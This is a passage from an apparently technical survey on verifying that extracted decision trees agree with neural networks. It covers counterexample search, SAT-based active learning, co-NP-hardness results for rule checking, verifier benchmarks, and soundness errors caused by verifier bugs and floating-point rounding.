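The loop ends when a verifier proves that the network and the tree agree in every leaf. If full agreement can't be achieved, the loop needs a weaker goal, such as correcting only counterexamples where the network's margin is above 0.05. In the running example, it would then end after 14 corrections, with 31 leaves and a proof of agreement wherever the margin is above 0.05.

The tree also needs a size limit if people are to read it. Some networks cannot be closely matched by a small tree, and the loop will then keep adding to the tree without getting close. Weiss and colleagues saw this problem when extracting an automaton from a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network made no mistakes on its training and test sets, but their method soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After 178 seconds, L* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy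 on the training set was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. Similarly, if a tree keeps growing while its fidelity on new random inputs stays the same, there may be no small tree that matches the network.

*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (Huang and Jin, 2025) uses a solver to decide when to stop. The method considers all full trees of a given depth over yes-or-no features. With three features and depth 2, each tree has three tests and four leaves, so there are 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 trees. One logical formula describes all the trees that fit the answers so far. For each input not yet queried, the method estimates how many of these trees would output 0 and how many would output 1, then queries the input that divides them most evenly.

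Different trees can compute the same function, so the number of remaining trees may stop falling before it reaches one. The method then uses a SAT solver to look for two remaining trees and an input on which they differ. If no such pair exists, it stops and returns any of the remaining trees. The largest experiment, with five features and depth 4, started with 2 × 10¹⁵ trees. About 41 million were left when the count stopped falling, and the solver showed in less than a second that they all computed the same function.

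By then the method had queried 26 of the 32 possible inputs, and choosing a single query had taken up to about 4,000 seconds. Running a network on all 32 inputs would have been much quicker. The approach makes more sense when each query is expensive, for example when it requires a laboratory experiment.

The solver compares the remaining trees only with one another, so it identifies the unknown function only if that function is one of the trees considered. Suppose a network has two yes-or-no features and answers 1 only if both are 1, while the learner considers only trees with a single test. After the queries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the only function left is "answer 1 if x1 is 1", so the learner stops. This tree is wrong at (1, 0). An equivalence check against the network would return that input. No tree with a single test fits all four answers, so the loop would have to allow a second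 test.

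## What an unsuccessful search shows and what a proof shows

Once we confirm a counterexample on the original network and tree, it proves that the two disagree. In the 2025 verification competition, some tools reported outputs that differed from the network's actual outputs, so Kaulen and colleagues used only the reported inputs.

An unsuccessful search and a proof are harder to interpret.

### When a search finds nothing

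When a gradient search finds no disagreement, only its random starting points can be used to bound how often the models disagree. The search chooses each later point from the one before it, so these points are not independent draws from any stated distribution, and adding more of them does not tighten the bound. Suppose a search starts from 300 independent uniform points and takes 5,000 steps from each without finding a disagreement. It makes 1.5 million comparisons, but we can conclude only what 300 random draws would show, that the models disagree on at most 1% of inputs, with 95% confidence.

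Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to have counterexamples that gradient searches miss. They chose a random point near the edge of a box around an input and trained the network to misclassify that point by a very small margin, while also training it to give the correct answer at the points that a gradient search found in the box. They then searched again with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second collection of attacks. These searches missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks.

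These counterexamples lie very close to correctly classified inputs. In one network with 25 inputs, the average distance was about 0.00026, while the boxes had sides of length 1. A cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction fills about one part in 10^82 of such a box. The region of wrong answers may be larger than that cube, but random sampling would probably still miss it. The sample would, however, support the true claim that disagreement is rare.

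A disagreement can also be hard to find because the searcher can't see the weights. Suppose that an input has 64 yes-or-no features and that the network has one hidden unit,

g = ReLU(number of features that match a secret pattern − 63).

The network outputs 1 if g is above 0, which happens only when all 64 features match the pattern. A tree that always outputs 0 disagrees with it on exactly one of the 2^64 possible inputs. Each failed query rules out only the input it tested, so at a million queries a second, the search would take about 290,000 years on average. Anyone with the weights could read the pattern from them. More generally, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models differ in ways that no efficient search can find by queries alone.

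### Why proof is costly

A verifier would find the secret pattern almost at once, because it has to check only two cases, g off and g on. Proof takes a lot of computation when units can be on or off in many combinations.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard it is to check a rule of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". The results cover four kinds of rule:

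- axis-aligned rules, whose conditions combine ranges for single features;
- oblique rules, whose conditions combine linear inequalities;
- M-of-N rules, which apply when at least, at most or exactly M of N conditions hold;
- monotonicity rules, such as "raising income never lowers the score for approval".

Wurm proves that checking each kind is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The same holds for Boolean networks, in which inputs are 0 or 1, weights are −1, 0 or 1, and each unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its weighted sum (the Heaviside function).

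A problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, that evidence is a counterexample, an input on which the network and the tree disagree. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

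Wurm's proof for ReLU networks turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies q clauses, such as "a or b or not c". Let

f(u) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1),

which cuts off u below 0 and above 1. Each variable i becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, with two hidden values:

- f(2xᵢ − 1), which is positive only if xᵢ is above 0.5, meaning "true";
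- f(1 − 2xᵢ), which is positive only if xᵢ is below 0.5, meaning "false".

For each clause, the network adds the three hidden values that would satisfy it and applies f to the sum. The result c is positive only if at least one of the three is positive. The last unit computes

v = ReLU(c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1)).

Each c is at most 1, so v is positive only if every clause has a positive value. If the puzzle has a solution, v equals 1 at that solution, and otherwise v is zero everywhere.

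Let class 1 have score v and class 0 have score 0, with ties going to class 0. A tree with a single leaf that outputs 0 agrees with this network on all inputs exactly when the puzzle has no solution. So the check can be hard even for a tree with no tests.

Choosing true or false for a variable means choosing which of its units is on. A linear program can check each on-off pattern quickly, but 50 variables allow about 10^15 combinations. No known method can rule them all out efficiently for every network.

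Having few inputs doesn't guarantee an easy proof either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves co-NP-completeness for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. These networks can have any number of layers, so the result is consistent with Chang and colleagues' polynomial limit for a fixed number of layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the worst-case running time must grow with the number of inputs about as fast as it does for simple enumeration.

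### Worst cases and measured performance

These theorems rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, assuming that the usual beliefs about complexity are true. They don't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that some networks with one hidden layer remain hard to verify on average after small random noise is added to every weight, so their hardness doesn't depend on the weights having exact values. Soltanalian also points out that this result doesn't show whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

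Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 690 problems about image classifiers in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. They counted a problem as solved if the verifier returned a proof or a real counterexample. The table compares ordinary case splitting, the competition winner α,β-CROWN, and the greedy version of Oliva, their own method.

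| Images | ReLU units | Problems | Ordinary splitting | α,β-CROWN | Oliva |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Handwritten digits | 512 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 95 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,024 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 67 |
| Objects and animals | 3,172 | 173 | 42 | 58 | 154 |
| Objects and animals | 6,244 | 196 | 40 | 63 | 131 |
| Objects and animals | 6,756 | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 |

Verifiers can therefore settle many problems about networks with thousands of units. Zhang and colleagues also left out problems that an ordinary splitting method could solve before making any splits, so the success rates would be higher on an unselected set. But each problem covered only small changes to one image, and a leaf of a readable tree usually covers a much larger region of inputs.

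*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods for finding inputs on which two networks disagree. The paper's new method, NNEquiv, passes whole sets of inputs through both networks and splits a set when a unit is on for only some inputs in the set. The older method, MILPEquiv, describes both networks in one mixed-integer program.

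Teuber and colleagues used nine pairs of networks. Four pairs came from aircraft collision avoidance and had five inputs, with 300 hidden units in each original network. The other five classified digits from 64 pixels. Earlier tests of MILPEquiv had included a digit pair with 84 hidden units in total, and the new tests added larger networks. Each method had two minutes for each of 900 input regions. NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of them, and the better of two versions of MILPEquiv found one in 315.

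The result shows how quickly the methods reach a counterexample, but not whether they can reach one that is hard to find. Teuber and colleagues built each region around an input where random sampling had already found a disagreement, so running both networks at the centre of each region would have solved all 900 cases.

The ranking was also different for proofs. NNEquiv was faster on all four aircraft pairs, and MILPEquiv reached the three-hour time limit on three of them. On the digit pairs, MILPEquiv was faster in four cases out of five.

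### Searching before proving

Verifiers often start with a quick gradient search because a single counterexample makes the slow proof unnecessary. A search can also shrink the remaining problem. To find the misclassified input closest to a given image, Zhu and colleagues first run a gradient search, which finds some misclassified input at a distance d. The closest one can't be farther away, so an exact solver has to examine only the inputs within d. Fewer units can switch in this smaller region, which makes the exact problem easier. The combination was up to 69 times faster than three other complete verifiers and still found the closest input. The same method would find the counterexample closest to a particular person's record, which may be more useful for correcting a tree than one far from all the data.

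Oliva keeps searching for counterexamples during the proof. After splitting the problem, it first checks the cases where a counterexample seems most likely, based on how badly the bounds fail and how many units are already fixed. If there is no counterexample, Oliva still has to work through the cases, so it remains sound and complete.

Oliva's greedy version was 2.2 times faster than ordinary splitting on the median problem and 81 times faster on the best one. The gains were largest on problems with a counterexample. In the worst case, Oliva took about 50 times as long as ordinary splitting, although Zhang and colleagues expected it to lose little speed on problems without a counterexample.

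### Errors in the verifier

A proof is reliable only if the program that produced it is correct. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem about a group of image networks. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be invalid because of an issue with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues planted their hidden counterexamples to expose such errors. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong, even if no search can find the counterexample. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both "proved" all nine false claims about one network when they split cases by unit. Both used the same software library, which handled one type of layer incorrectly. Their agreement would therefore have been poor evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

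The 2023 version of Marabou reported that it had proved 29 of 30 false claims about three other networks, and the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version supported only one of these networks and made no such error on it. Some verifiers write out their proofs so that a separate program can check each step, which means people have to trust less software.

### Rounding

Most verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact numbers, but computers round their results. A correct proof can therefore fail for the network in use. In the running example, the proof for leaf C covers the point where both features are 0.75000001, and the tree outputs 1 there. Suppose the tree reads the features in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, and the network reads them in single precision, which keeps about seven. The network then receives 0.75 for each feature, its hidden unit is zero, and it outputs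 0. If we round the features to single precision before either model reads them, the two agree everywhere in the leaf again.

This remedy is not enough for larger networks, because the rounding error in a long sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks to exploit this dependence. Their digit classifiers correctly classified 98.11% of test images in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected every such network, and all eight missed a failure triggered by a change in numerical precision.

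Networks that nobody has tampered with seem much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a program that certifies that small changes to an image can't change a network's answer. Its certificates are correct for exact arithmetic. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, measured as straight-line distance. At the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3, a gradient search found no false certificate for a test image, though it may have missed some.

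Murray then altered the weights by adding large numbers that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But for 24 of its 9,549 certified test images, the search now found an image within the certified distance that the classifier labeled differently.

Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores and issues a certificate only if the margin is large enough to absorb it. A leaf check could do the same, but it would leave a thin strip unproved wherever the margin approaches zero, as it does near the corner of leaf C. Szász and colleagues suggest another approach, interval arithmetic, for computers that always perform the same operations in the same order. Its bounds are valid if it follows that order and uses the same precision and rounding.

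A verifier can also analyse the code that runs the network, including its rounding, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general program verifiers on 912 problems. In one configuration, CBMC returned 375 correct verdicts and 69 false alarms. ESBMC returned no wrong verdicts, but solved only 131 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

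### A proof about a different model

A simplified network is often easier to verify than the original. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) shows what a proof about one covers, using the task of deciding whether a piece of text needs a single or a double closing quotation mark. Somani first looked for a small part of a language model, called a circuit, that makes this decision. A circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, so it could not pass an exact check.

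Somani then made the model easier to verify by removing its normalisation layers, replacing two of its attention heads (the parts that move information between words) with short programs, and adjusting only the parameters attached to those programs. The new model contained a circuit with three connections. A verifier proved in 67 seconds that this circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

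That proof does not show how the original model makes the decision. When Somani disabled the two attention heads before replacing them, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, so it must have had another way to reach the answer. The proof also covers only the listed prompts, and a solver found a counterexample outside the list. Like many other proofs, this one assumes exact arithmetic.

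In another experiment, Somani left the circuit unchanged and trained a small ReLU network to imitate it. A solver then compared the ReLU network with a readable program meant to explain the circuit. The program had matched every example in the data, but the solver found an input on which the program chose a double quotation mark while the circuit and the ReLU network chose a single one.

The same reasoning applies when someone rounds a network's weights or removes some of its units before comparing it with a tree. If, everywhere in the valid domain, the tree agrees with the simplified network and the simplified network agrees with the original, then the tree also agrees with the original there. Both agreements need a proof, not just high fidelity. Alternatively, one can use the simplified network in practice, so that the proof covers the model that makes the decisions.

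Even a proof about the right network covers only its answers, not its scores. Wurm shows that a finite set of axis-aligned, oblique and M-of-N rules can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output only if that output is constant. Otherwise, one can change the output slightly in some region without breaking any rule. A tree may therefore match the network's answer on every input without reliably showing how close the network was to choosing another class.

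### What each verdict supports

The proofs in the table assume a correct verifier. They cover a network in use only if the verifier also accounts for rounding.

| Method | Access needed | Possible verdict | What the verdict supports |
|--|--|--|--|
| Any method, then running both original models | Both models' answers | Confirmed counterexample | The models do not agree on the whole valid domain |
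| Random sampling of a finished tree | The network's answers and a way to draw inputs | No disagreement in m draws | At most about 3/m disagreement under that distribution, with 95% confidence |
| Gradient search | The network's gradients, usually from its weights | Nothing found | No limit on disagreement beyond the one from random starting points |
| Running every valid input | The network's answers and a small finite domain | All answers match | Agreement on the whole domain, if the models always run in the same way |
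| Sound but incomplete verifier | The network's weights and structure | Proof | Agreement on the region checked |
| Sound but incomplete verifier | The same | No verdict | Nothing, since the bounds may be too loose |
| Complete verifier | The same | Proof | Agreement on the region checked |
| Complete verifier | The same | Out of time or memory | Agreement only on the parts already proved |
| Verifier applied to a simplified network | The simplified network's weights and structure | Proof | Agreement with the simplified network only, unless a second proof links it to the original |
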